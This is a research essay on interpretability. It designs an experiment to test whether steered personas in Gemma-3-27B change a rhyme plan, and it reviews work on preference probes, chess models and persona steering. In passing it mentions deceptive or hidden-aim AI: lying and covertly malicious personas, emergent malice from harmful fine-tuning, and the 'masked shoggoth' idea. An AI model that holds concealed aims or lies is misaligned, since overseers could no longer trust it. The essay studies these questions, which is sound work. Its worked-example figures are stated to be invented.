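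Steering also made the evil persona choose harmless tasks over harmful ones, against the instructions in its prompt, which suggests that the vector does more than strengthen obedience to the persona prompt. But the vector might make a task more salient, so that any speaker would pick it regardless of that speaker's preferences. Gilg and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence doesn't rule this out.

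The probabilities are also so close to 0 and 1 that differences between personas might not show. But when the researchers added the vector to only one of two harmless tasks, the Assistant still chose that task about half the time, while the evil persona's rate rose above 70%.

Gilg and colleagues then removed the direction from the activations instead of adding it. The model's choices matched its usual ones in 98% to 99% of pairs, and removing a random direction changed more of them. So adding the direction is enough to change a choice, but the model does not need it to choose. Speakers may share a direction that researchers can use to steer them, even if the speakers do not normally rely on it.

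The vector's effect also depends on who is speaking. Adding it while the model answered open-ended questions raised a judge's evilness rating from 3.14 to 4.9 for the evil persona, but the rating stayed at 1.02, the bottom of the scale, for the Assistant. The vector seems to amplify whatever the current speaker favors. If part of a rhyme plan worked this way, the signal at the line break might represent "the ending this speaker would like" rather than a particular word. Copying the pirate's signal into the Assistant's run would then produce "night", and a researcher could wrongly conclude that the two speakers had planned the same word.

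### A stored choice in the same layers as the rhyme

One of the study's experiments comes closer to planning. Gilg and colleagues ran Gemma-3-27B on two tasks in one order, saved the activations at the end-of-turn token, and copied them into a run with the same tasks in the reverse order. Copying all layers changed the model's choice in the second run in 57% of 9,611 cases. When they copied one layer at a time, the rate was near zero up to layer 24, above half in layers 28 to 34, and near zero again at layer 35.

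These are almost the same layers in which the rhyme becomes available at the line break. Ma and Rui found that the heads that deliver it are in layers 28 and 30, and that patching works best at layer 33. Both sites also come just before the model starts a new stretch of text. This could mean that Gemma stores different kinds of decisions in a similar way, or only that most decisions in this model can be changed in its middle layers.

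Further patches tested what the token stores. In a sample where the ordinary patch changed 84% of choices, replacing the receiver's tasks with unrelated ones reduced the rate to 31%. Renaming "Task A" and "Task B" as "Task 1" and "Task 2" reduced it only to 75%. So the signal is partly about which position to pick, but mostly about the particular task.

The stored choice falls short of a plan in the sense that matters for couplets. Only a few fixed formatting tokens separate it from the model's reply, so there are no words that could lead up to the choice. The donor and receiver also had the same speaker. A researcher could easily extend the experiment by copying the evil persona's choice into the Assistant's run and seeing whether the Assistant picks the harmful task. This would test whether a decision that the model is known to store carries over from one speaker to another.

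### Prompted characters and trained characters

The shared preference signal is much weaker when the persona has been trained into the network's weights. Gilg and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen-3.5-122B to be a sadist. A probe trained on the Assistant scored 0.94 when predicting the Assistant's utilities but −0.10 when predicting the sadist's. A probe trained on the sadist scored 0.71 on the sadist's utilities but only +0.05 on the Assistant's. However, on eleven characters that other researchers had trained into Llama-3.1-8B, the Assistant's probe beat the baseline every time. For a covertly malicious character, it scored 0.25 against a baseline of −0.14.

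The two results may differ because of the model's size, the training method or the character. Gilg and colleagues suggest that a smaller model might compress everyone's preferences into a shared space while a larger one keeps them separate. They also could not steer the larger model's choices with the preference vector. The largest effect in any layer was 0.06, compared with 0.94 in Gemma. This may be partly because the larger model sends each token through only some of its components.

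Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, found a similar divide between playing a character and being trained into one. They had Llama 3.3 70B play historical figures such as Darwin, and used a truth probe to measure how true the model represented false claims that the person would have believed, such as that a "luminiferous aether" carries light. On the probe's scale, typical false statements score 0 and typical true ones score 1. Fine-tuning the model on 300 answers in character moved the scores of these claims by only 0.05. They also trained a model on narrow harmful data, which can make it broadly malicious, and this moved the scores of claims that deny or excuse historical atrocities by 0.28. Prompts also changed what the model said but had little effect on what it represented as true.

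Sturgeon and colleagues measure what the network treats as true, while Gilg and colleagues' preference probe measures what the speaker favors. The preference probe also separates true statements from false ones, and this separation reverses when a prompt makes Gemma a compulsive liar. The two findings need not conflict, because a liar can know the truth and prefer to say something else. Together they suggest that a prompted persona changes the network's valuations more than its knowledge.

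For couplets, this would mean that a pirate vector changes which rhyme for "fright" the network uses but leaves its information about which words rhyme intact. A persona vector doesn't change the weights, so it should act more like a prompt than like fine-tuning, but nobody has tested this with either probe.

### A chess model that plays below its knowledge

Chess makes it easier to separate what a model knows from what it chooses, because software can check every fact about the board. *Playing Dumb* (Jiao, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) studies Maia-2, a network that predicts the move a human player of a given rating would make. The researcher supplies the position and one of 11 rating groups, from below 1100 to 2000 and above. Changing the rating group while keeping the position and the weights fixed changes only the simulated player.

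Jiao and colleagues used more than a million chess positions in which Maia-2 predicts a serious mistake at the lowest rating and the best move at higher ones. They trained probes for 172 concepts, such as a threat to a particular piece. The probes averaged about 96% accuracy after each of the network's two transformer blocks, and accuracy barely changed with the rating. Probes trained at one rating also worked at the others. So the network still represents threats when it predicts the moves of a beginner who overlooks them.

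They then froze the rest of the network and retrained only its output layer, which turns the final internal state into a move. They trained a separate layer for each of 71 concepts. In the lowest rating band, the share of best moves rose from 14.4% to 82.8%. When they trained the output layer only on states from the highest rating, the share in the lowest band still reached 80.0%. Amplifying features linked to the concept, without any retraining, raised the share to 42.7%, compared with 16.3% for random features.

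The rating takes effect before the output layer. It enters both transformer blocks, where it changes what attention selects. The output layer is the same for every rating and does not receive the rating directly, so if its moves for the same position differ between ratings, the states that reach it must already differ.

Retraining the output layer can repair a problem that arose earlier in the model. Suppose the final state has two numbers, the first for a threat to the queen and the second for how strongly the simulated player responds to threats. The rating changes the second number inside the blocks, so the state is (1, −2) for a beginner and (1, 2) for an expert. The original output layer adds the numbers, so the best move scores −1 for the beginner, who misses it, and 3 for the expert, who finds it. A retrained output layer that reads only the first number gives the move a score of 1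 for both players, and both find it. A probe for the threat would also work equally well on both.

The recovery result therefore shows what information is available in the beginner's state, but not where the rating has its effect. The retrained layers also have an advantage over the original. Each is trained only on positions where its own concept matters, so it can learn to respond to that threat every time. On positions that depend on other concepts, these layers did worse than the original from the second-lowest rating band upward.

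The couplet experiment could lead to the same mistake. If a researcher trained a new readout that recovers "night" from the pirate's activations, it might only be detecting some information about the Assistant's preferred ending that survived the steering. Its success would not show that the pirate vector acts after the plan forms.

The 172 concepts also describe the current board, and Jiao and colleagues leave planning over several moves to future work. Any simulated player needs to represent where the pieces are and what they threaten, so a shared representation of the board is less surprising than a shared plan would be.

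### Steering the skill of a simulated player

An earlier chess experiment did steer the simulated speaker with a vector. In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) trained two small language models on the text of 16 million human games, with no information about the rules. Estimating the players' skill helps such a model predict the next character. Karvonen built a skill vector from the difference in mean activations between 2,000 games by strong players and 2,000 by weak ones.

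Karvonen then had the models play 5,000 games in each condition against the weakest level of the chess engine Stockfish. Some games began normally and others after 20 random moves. Draws counted as half a win.

| Model and start | No vector | Vector added | Vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 layers, normal | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| 8 layers, normal | 49.6% | 54.8% | 5.5% |
| 16 layers, random moves | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |
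| 8 layers, random moves | 15.7% | 31.3% | 3.6% |

Twenty random moves at the start of a game look like the work of bad players, so a model trained to predict text should continue the game badly. Karvonen's skill probe classified 99.4% of such games as low-skill, which supports this explanation. Adding the vector restored some of the model's ability, apparently by changing its estimate of the players' skill.

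Karvonen also trained probes that identified the contents of each square with up to 99.6% accuracy. After a piece was deleted from the model's internal board, 92% of the model's moves were legal on the altered board, compared with about 41% without the intervention. This work therefore had both parts of a joint experiment, a vector for the player's skill and a causally tested reading of the board, but it tested them separately. Reading the model's candidate moves with and without the skill vector would have come close to the couplet experiment.

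Karvonen proposed that the model works out the board and a range of possible moves in parallel with the players' skill, then uses the skill estimate to select a move in the last layers. If so, personas would share a planner and affect only the late choice of move. The evidence is that skill probes are most accurate in the final layer, but this is weak because skill probes also became more accurate with depth in untrained networks with random weights.

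### A move computed and then rejected

There is better evidence that a network can compute one continuation and then output another, but it comes from a network with no persona. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, studied the move-selecting network of the chess engine Leela Chess Zero. They converted each layer's activations directly into move probabilities, skipping the later layers. In 8,648 puzzles, an intermediate layer favored the winning move but the final output did not.

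The network still looked ahead in these puzzles. Probes could read the player's following move in the winning line, and patching that move's target square reduced the probability of the correct first move. But the late layers increasingly favored safe play, and many of the rejected solutions were sacrifices. When Sandmann and colleagues steered the network against this preference, it recovered 71.7% of the rejected solutions.

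A persona could work in the same way. At the line break, the pirate and the Assistant might both plan to end the second line with "night", and the pirate's taste for violence might change the word to "fight" only near the end of the line. A probe at the line break would then identify the plan correctly but fail to predict the final word. To distinguish this from a plan that had changed from the start, a researcher would need to patch the line break and also steer the second line alone.

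### When a steered model's words and choices disagree

A steered model's explanation of its choice is a poor substitute for reading its plan. Sun and Zhang (2026), in *Persona Vectors in Games*, built trait vectors for altruism and forgiveness in Qwen2.5-7B and had the steered model play economic games. In the Dictator Game, where the model decides how much of $100 to give another player, it gave $15 on average without steering and up to $55 with the altruism vector. In its explanations, the word "utility" appeared 1.5 times per response when they steered away from altruism and almost never when they steered toward it.

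In other games, steering changed the model's explanation more than its choice. In the Apology Game, where the model decides how much to pay someone it has harmed, strong steering tripled the altruism rating but raised the payment by only 50%. In the Trust Game, the model decides how much money to entrust to the other player. When steered with the forgiveness vector after a betrayal, it wrote more about rebuilding confidence but sent less money, often around $30. A language model rated these answers as highly forgiving.

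Sending a small sum after a betrayal could reasonably count as cautious forgiveness, so the disagreement between the stated attitude and the amount depends partly on assuming that forgiving players send more. Still, the vector clearly affected the two differently. Sun and Zhang did not read the model's internal plans, so they can't tell whether it chose the amount before it wrote the explanation. Likewise, in the couplet experiment, a line full of pirate talk would be weak evidence that the model had planned a different ending under the pirate persona.

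Vectors for what the model expects of the other player changed its predictions about that player more than vectors for its own behavior did. The model therefore seems to represent its own generosity and the other player's at least partly separately.

Even a persona that is fully present may leave most decisions unchanged. In *ANIMASK*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) had six language models play characters in 40 stories and examined 3,846 decisions. For each decision, they removed the persona from the prompt, kept the situation the same, and compared the actions taken with and without the persona. A judge model rated every action on a five-step scale from yielding to crossing a line by force or deception. In three out of four decisions, the action taken without the persona fell within the range that the persona allowed. The persona demonstrably changed the outcome in fewer than one in five.

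Zhang and colleagues measured only behavior, on a scale coarse enough to miss many differences between two actions. But their result suggests that in randomly chosen couplets, the Assistant and the pirate may usually plan the same ending because they have no reason to differ. Testing whether a plan can follow the speaker requires first lines for which the two speakers reliably write different endings.

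### Shared machinery and its rivals

The preference results fit a shared mechanism whose content changes with the speaker better than they fit the other two possible answers to the couplet question. The same direction carries information about what different speakers favor, and steering along it changes every speaker's choices. The chess results are compatible with this, since one readout works for simulated players of every strength. But both studies changed the speaker through the model's input rather than by steering a persona.

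The main rival view is that speakers have their own machinery. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), two members of the preference study's team, argue for a version of this view in *Where is the Mind?*, where they hold that dedicated mechanisms support some personas, including the Assistant and the evil persona. The failed transfer to the fine-tuned sadist fits their view, and so does the fact that the Assistant's probe misses a large part of each persona's preferences. However, a mechanism that produces a character does not necessarily do that character's planning. They also think that many characters a model can play are too unstable to count as personas, and a pirate who exists for one couplet may be one of them.

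The sharing could also be an effect of role-play. Danilov and colleagues found that role-play personas have more in common with the Assistant than story characters do. All the personas in the main preference experiments were role-play personas, so their probes may transfer for that reason alone. Gilg and colleagues have some evidence against this. After they accounted for the preferences of the two personas in each pairing, the remaining predictions resembled the mathematician's preferences slightly more than the Assistant's, and resembled Aura's and the strategist's about as much as the Assistant's. They did not test a story character, which would be a more direct check.

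The same analysis bears on the "masked shoggoth" that Anthropic describes. If the network's own aims shaped every persona's choices, we might expect probes trained on different personas to pick up a common set of preferences. Gilg and colleagues found no clear sign of such a set. This counts somewhat against the idea, but a linear probe trained on choices between everyday tasks could easily miss an aim that rarely affects those choices.

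The step from preferences to plans is the weakest part of the case for shared planning. In the preference experiments, both tasks are in the prompt and the model only has to pick one. The chess concepts describe a board that the network receives as input. A planned rhyme is not in the prompt, so the model has to come up with the word and then write toward it. Speakers might share a mechanism for comparing options but still generate those options differently. Steering has also been least effective for roles with goals.

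In the couplet experiment, the first line determines the rhyme sound whoever is speaking, so the sound is more like a chess concept, while the choice between "night" and "fight" is more like a preference. If the analogy holds, a probe for the sound should transfer almost perfectly between the Assistant and the pirate. A probe for the particular word should transfer less well, and one trained on the Assistant should be biased toward the word the Assistant prefers.

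## A complete experiment worked through with numbers

Nobody has run the couplet experiment, but one open model, Gemma-3-27B, has a planning site at the line break, and researchers have already published most of the tools for steering the model and reading its activations. The design below uses published numbers where they exist, but the results in the worked example are invented.

### One model in two versions

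Google released Gemma-3-27B in a base version and an instruction-tuned, or chat-trained, version. A result from one version may not hold in the other. Google DeepMind covered both in Gemma Scope 2, its collection of sparse autoencoders and transcoders for every layer, but other work is less complete:

| Component | Version of the model |
|---|---|
| Patching at the line break (Ma and Rui) | Not specified |
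| Rhyme steering at the line break (*What's the plan?*) | Both |
| Preference steering (Gilg and colleagues) | Instruction-tuned |
| Verbalizer for layer 41 (kitft) | Instruction-tuned |
| Role vectors (Lu and colleagues) | Gemma 2 27B, an older model |

The instruction-tuned version is the better choice because its default speaker is the Assistant and it fits the verbalizer. The researcher first has to repeat the patching result on this version, since Ma and Rui may have used the base model. The researcher also has to build the persona vectors from scratch, and can't use the rhyme features that Hanna and Ameisen found because those are from Qwen3.

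According to kitft's *nla-gemma3-27b-L41-av*, the verbalizer reads the output of layer 41, while patching works best at layer 33. Layer 41 is probably not too late to read the rhyme plan. Adding a rhyme vector at the line break in layer 40 still redirects most couplets, so later layers must still use rhyme information from that position. Neuronpedia's public demo of the verbalizer on this model includes a poetry-planning example.

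These tools have also been used before on a model that was writing about something else. *Intentional control of internal states in Gemma 3 27B* repeated an Anthropic experiment in which a model represents a concept more strongly when told to think about it while writing an unrelated sentence. The effect also appeared, much more visibly, when the author measured it with Gemma Scope 2 and with the verbalizer.

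### The prompt and the speakers

The user asks for a rhyming couplet, and the Assistant's turn already contains the first line, "She felt a sudden sense of fright," followed by a line break. The model writes the second line, which has to rhyme with "fright", but the speaker can choose "night", "light", "fight" or another word.

Four speakers complete the line:

| Speaker | Expected ending |
|---|---|
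| Assistant, unsteered | "night" |
| Pirate | "fight" |
| Village preacher | "light" |
| Insurance investigator | No rhyme |

The investigator writes reports, so a typical second line might be "and then inspected the rear door for damage". These expectations are guesses that the researcher should check with persona prompts before building any vectors. Gemma-3-27B has no separate system message, so the persona text goes at the start of the user's message, as in the experiments by Gilg and colleagues. In the steered runs, the user's message is the same for every speaker.

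The pirate and the preacher should prefer different words because role vectors have a lot in common. *What Roles Do System Prompts Really Assign?* (2026) studied vectors for six occupations and found that 36% to 84% of each vector's squared length lay along a direction shared by all six. The remaining, role-specific part is therefore 40% to 80% as long as the whole vector. If steering toward each character made "fight" more likely, the shared part could be the cause. It is a much less likely cause if steering toward the pirate favors "fight" and steering toward the preacher favors "light".

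The researcher can also steer with the role-specific part alone. In a Qwen model, that part produced a gain of 16.9 percentage points, compared with 22.8 for the whole vector and 4.4 for the shared part alone. In the same paper, the vectors for a Llama model were stable and easy to tell apart but barely steered it, so the researcher has to judge the vectors by the couplets the steered model writes.

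The experiment needs many first lines for which the speakers prefer different endings, and these may be hard to find. *What's the plan?* looked for lines that strongly favored "night" or "light". It started with 20 couplets for each word and kept only the handful whose first line led to the intended word at least 80% of the time. The cutoff can be lower here, but the researcher will probably still need to write several hundred candidates.

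Choosing lines by their results also exaggerates the difference between speakers. Suppose the pirate ends a line with "fight" half the time, and the researcher keeps every line where "fight" appears in at least 12 of 20 samples. That line has a 25% chance of passing by luck. The researcher should therefore discard the samples used for selection and generate new ones for the experiment.

### From the unsteered plan to the crossed patches

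The first measurement uses no persona. The researcher generates second lines for every prompt and counts the endings. The researcher then patches the activations at the line break of a "fear" couplet into the "fright" couplet in layers 28 to 40. If the endings don't change to rhyme with "fear", the experiment stops here.

A second control tests whether the line break carries a specific word as well as the rhyme sound. The donor is another Assistant couplet that rhymes with "fright" but strongly favors "fight". How often this patch produces "fight" indicates how well the line break can carry a word preference when the speaker doesn't change. The rate may be well below 100%, because steering this model between "night" and "light" moved the probability by at most 50%.

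Next, the researcher sets the strength of each persona vector. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* expresses it as a fraction of the average activation length at the last token of the prompt, which here is the line break. Using only that token is sensible for Gemma-3-27B because Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that a few of the model's activations are far longer than the rest, which could inflate an average over all tokens.

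Gilg and colleagues provide a rough upper limit on steering strength. When they added their preference vector at every token in layer 25, at most 4% of answers were incoherent at strengths up to 0.05, compared with 11% at 0.07 and 97% at 0.10. A pirate vector may behave differently, but 0.02, 0.03, 0.05 and 0.07 are reasonable strengths to try first.

Each persona then runs in three arms:

| Arm | Layer | Tokens with the vector on |
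|---|---|---|
| Early | 20 | First line and line break |
| Late | 34 | First line and line break |
| Second line | 20 | Second line only |

Layer 20 is within layers 17 to 26, where Gilg and colleagues could steer this model's choices. It is also eight layers before the first of the heads that bring the rhyme to the line break, which are in layers 28 and 30.

In the late arm, those heads have already run when the vector is added at layer 34. This arm still doesn't test wording alone, because if a rhyme vector can change the ending at layer 40, a persona vector at layer 34 could change a plan that has already formed. Only the second-line arm guarantees that the line break is the Assistant's. Comparing the early and late arms is still useful, since a change that appears only in the early arm must depend on what happens between layers 20 and 34.

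The researcher reads the plan at the line break in every run. At layer 33, one linear probe identifies the rhyme sound and another identifies the word. Both probes are trained on data that excludes the speaker under test. The verbalizer then generates 20 descriptions of the line-break activation at layer 41, and the researcher counts how many mention each candidate word. Single-token candidates are easiest to use, and about two-thirds of the rhyming words that *What's the plan?* tested are single tokens in Gemma 3.

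Finally, the researcher copies line-break activations between speakers at layer 33, after subtracting the persona's usual shift. Every speaker is a donor on both the "fright" and "fear" prompts. The investigator is not a receiver, because the researcher can't tell from an unrhymed line which rhyme the patch carried. The six controls for the vector's content, such as random vectors and a topic vector without a persona, run in the early arm.

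### Predictions to write down first

The table shows the results to expect from the pirate runs under each of the three possible answers. The ratio *S* compares rhyme patches between speakers with patches within one speaker.

| Measurement | Shared machinery, different plan | Different wording only | Separate machinery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word read at the pirate's line break | "fight" | "night" | Unreadable |
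| "Fight" endings, early arm | Many more | About the same | Many more |
| "Fight" endings, second-line arm | About the same | Many more | About the same |
| Pirate's "fright" activation in the Assistant's run | "fight" | "night" | "night" |
| *S* | Near 1 | Near 1 | Near 0 |
| Investigator's "fear" activation in the Assistant's "fright" run | Rhymes with "fear" | Rhymes with "fear" | Rhymes with "fright" |

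"More" and "about the same" are comparisons with the unsteered Assistant. The researcher should replace such terms with numbers in advance. For example, a difference of less than 10 percentage points could count as "about the same", an *S* above 0.8 as "near 1", and an *S* below 0.3 as "near 0". An *S* from 0.3 to 0.8 would then be a mixed result.

The rows are not equally reliable. In the early arm, later tokens can still attend to the steered first line, so the pirate persona may persist and change the word near the end. We therefore can't use "fight" endings in that arm to tell the first two answers apart without the patch in the fourth row. A low *S* is evidence of separate mechanisms only if patches between two pirate runs succeed.

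In the last row, the speaker is the investigator, who doesn't rhyme. Suppose the probe finds "-ear" at the investigator's line break after "fear", the investigator writes prose anyway, and the same activation makes the Assistant rhyme with "fear". The network would then have prepared a usable rhyme even though the investigator doesn't rhyme. We would expect this result if the same planning machinery ran for every speaker, but not if each character did its own planning.

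It would not prove that the machinery is shared, though. The three heads that attend most strongly from the line break to the rhyme word give it between 95% and 99% of their attention. They may copy the sound of the last word at every line break, in letters as well as poems, and the copy becomes a plan only when something later uses it. To test this, the researcher can place "She felt a sudden sense of fear," and a line break in an ordinary letter, then patch the activation at that line break into the "fright" couplet. If the couplet now rhymes with "fear", the investigator's result is only weak evidence about planning. The Assistant could also have made the plan, because the user still asked it for a couplet and the vector may not have fully replaced it.

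### Splitting the persona's effect

Suppose the early arm makes the pirate end many more lines with "fight". The researcher wants to know how much of this increase passes through the line break. Let $F(x, y)$ be the share of lines ending in "fight" when speaker $x$ writes the line with speaker $y$'s activation at the line break. The total effect splits into two parts:

$$\underbrace{F(P,P) - F(A,A)}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{F(A,P) - F(A,A)}_{\text{through the line break}} + \underbrace{F(P,P) - F(A,P)}_{\text{remainder}}$$

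These invented figures show how it works:

| Speaker | Line-break activation | Lines ending in "fight" |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant | Assistant's | 10% |
| Assistant | Pirate's | 35% |
| Pirate | Assistant's | 30% |
| Pirate | Pirate's | 60% |

The total effect is 60 − 10 = 50 percentage points. Copying the pirate's line break into the Assistant's run produces 35 − 10 = 25 points, or 50% of the effect. Copying the Assistant's line break into the pirate's run removes 60 − 30 = 30 points, or 60%. The line break therefore accounts for between 50% and 60% of the effect, depending on the direction of the swap. The 5-point difference between the two estimates is an interaction, and if it were much larger, a single percentage would be misleading.

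Half may be close to the most that a patch at this token can transfer. Suppose the patch raised "fight" by only 30 points in the control with two Assistant couplets. The pirate's patch raised it by 25 points, which is 83% as much. The control is a better standard than 100%, as long as the gap between its two couplets in how often they end in "fight" is about as large as the gap between the pirate and the Assistant.

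The vector is off during the second line in this arm, so the remaining 25 points must come from other tokens in the first line, most likely "fright" itself, and shouldn't be labeled "wording". *What's the plan?* blocked later tokens in Gemma-3-27B from attending to the line break, and the model still rhymed and planned well, as it did when only the last word was blocked. Blocking both did serious damage, and the words leading up to the rhyme set it up best when neither was blocked. The model evidently has two routes from the first line to the rhyme, and a persona could affect the plan through either.

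The researcher can measure the second route by also copying the pirate's activations at "fright". If the share of "fight" endings then rises from 35% to 50%, that word adds 15 points, and the remaining 10 come from the rest of the first line. In this invented case, 40 of the 50 points pass through two tokens that the model uses to prepare its rhyme, but patching only the line break would have shown 25.

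### How many couplets

Ma and Rui's rate for patching the line break has a 95% interval of about ±0.15, from five pairs of prompts with 20 lines each. The width of such an interval shrinks with the square root of the number of pairs, so an interval of ±0.05 requires

$$n = 5 \times \left(\frac{0.15}{0.05}\right)^2 = 45$$

pairs, if new pairs vary as much as the first five did. Sixty would be safer. Ma and Rui calculated their interval by resampling the five pairs, and with so few, this tends to understate the spread. Correcting the standard deviation for the small sample raises it from 0.17 to 0.19, and the required number of pairs to about 56.

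Generating more lines from the same prompts helps less than adding pairs, because most of the variation is between pairs. With 60 pairs and 20 lines each, the expected interval is about ±0.048. Doubling the lines per pair only reduces it to ±0.044, while doubling the pairs reduces it to ±0.034. Treating Ma and Rui's 100 lines as independent would have given ±0.09 and made the result look more certain than it is.

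The pairs should cover many rhyme sounds, since 60 versions of "fright" and "fear" would only support a conclusion about those two words. *What's the plan?* provides a good starting point, with 105 first lines for each of ten rhyme families. For each sound, the researcher has to decide in advance which word each persona should prefer.

Each condition then needs 60 × 20 = 1,200 lines. There is one unsteered condition, nine steered ones (3 personas × 3 arms), 24 for the patches (4 donors × 2 rhymes × 3 receivers) and 19 for random vectors. That makes 53 conditions and 63,600 lines, before the other controls. At roughly ten tokens per line, generating them with a 27-billion-parameter model is a small job, and finding the first lines will probably take longer.

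*S* will be less precise than the rates it combines. If all four rates are near 60%, each is known to within ±0.05, and their errors are independent, *S* is known to within about ±0.08. That precision is enough to tell 0.3 from 0.8, but not 0.8 from 0.9.

### False results and their signs

Several errors can produce a convincing result, and most of them bias it in a predictable direction. In the table, a plus marks an error that makes the persona's effect on the plan look larger than it is, and a minus marks one that makes it look smaller.

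| Error | What the researcher sees | Sign |
|---|---|---|
| Incoherent text | Fewer "night" endings | + |
| Lost rhyming, all lines counted | Fewer "night" endings | + |
| Lost rhyming, unrhymed lines dropped | Remaining lines resemble the Assistant's | − |
| Shifted probe | The same change in every couplet | + or − |
| Topic leakage | More "fight" endings | + |
| Vector applied too late | No change at the line break | − |
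| Vector too weak | No change anywhere | − |

*S* also falls if patches between speakers produce incoherent or unrhymed text more often than patches within one speaker. This drop can be mistaken for evidence that the speakers use separate machinery. Both problems are easy to detect if the researcher reports the shares of "fight", "night", other rhymes, unrhymed lines and nonsense for each condition. A real change of plan produces more "fight" and less "night" without changing the shares of unrhymed lines and nonsense.

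For the pirate, any probe error is probably positive, because the steering vector likely points toward "fight". If the probe fails completely on steered activations, the result would look like separate machinery, but the patches between speakers would still work.

A steering vector that is too weak is easily confused with a persona that has no effect on planning. *What Roles Do System Prompts Really Assign?* found that on questions outside a role's own field, models showed the role in at most 35% of cases, although the vectors from almost all of those runs still pointed to the correct role. So the activations can represent a pirate even when the text barely sounds like one. If the second lines don't sound like a pirate, an unchanged plan is only weak evidence that the persona doesn't affect planning.

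Patches and rhyme vectors can also be too strong. Hanna and Ameisen report that steering too hard toward a word can make a model write it where it doesn't fit, or write nothing else. *What's the plan?* found lines where a suitable rhyme appeared before the line's natural end. Counting every line that contains "fight" would overstate how well plans transfer, so the word should count only when it ends a coherent line.

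Topic leakage is the hardest of these errors to rule out, because it also produces fluent, rhyming lines with the expected word. The topic vector gives the best estimate of its size. Suppose that in the invented example, a vector about fighting but not pirates has an effect of 12 points through the line break. The pirate vector's effect was 25 points, so at most 13 of those are evidence that the speaker changed the plan.
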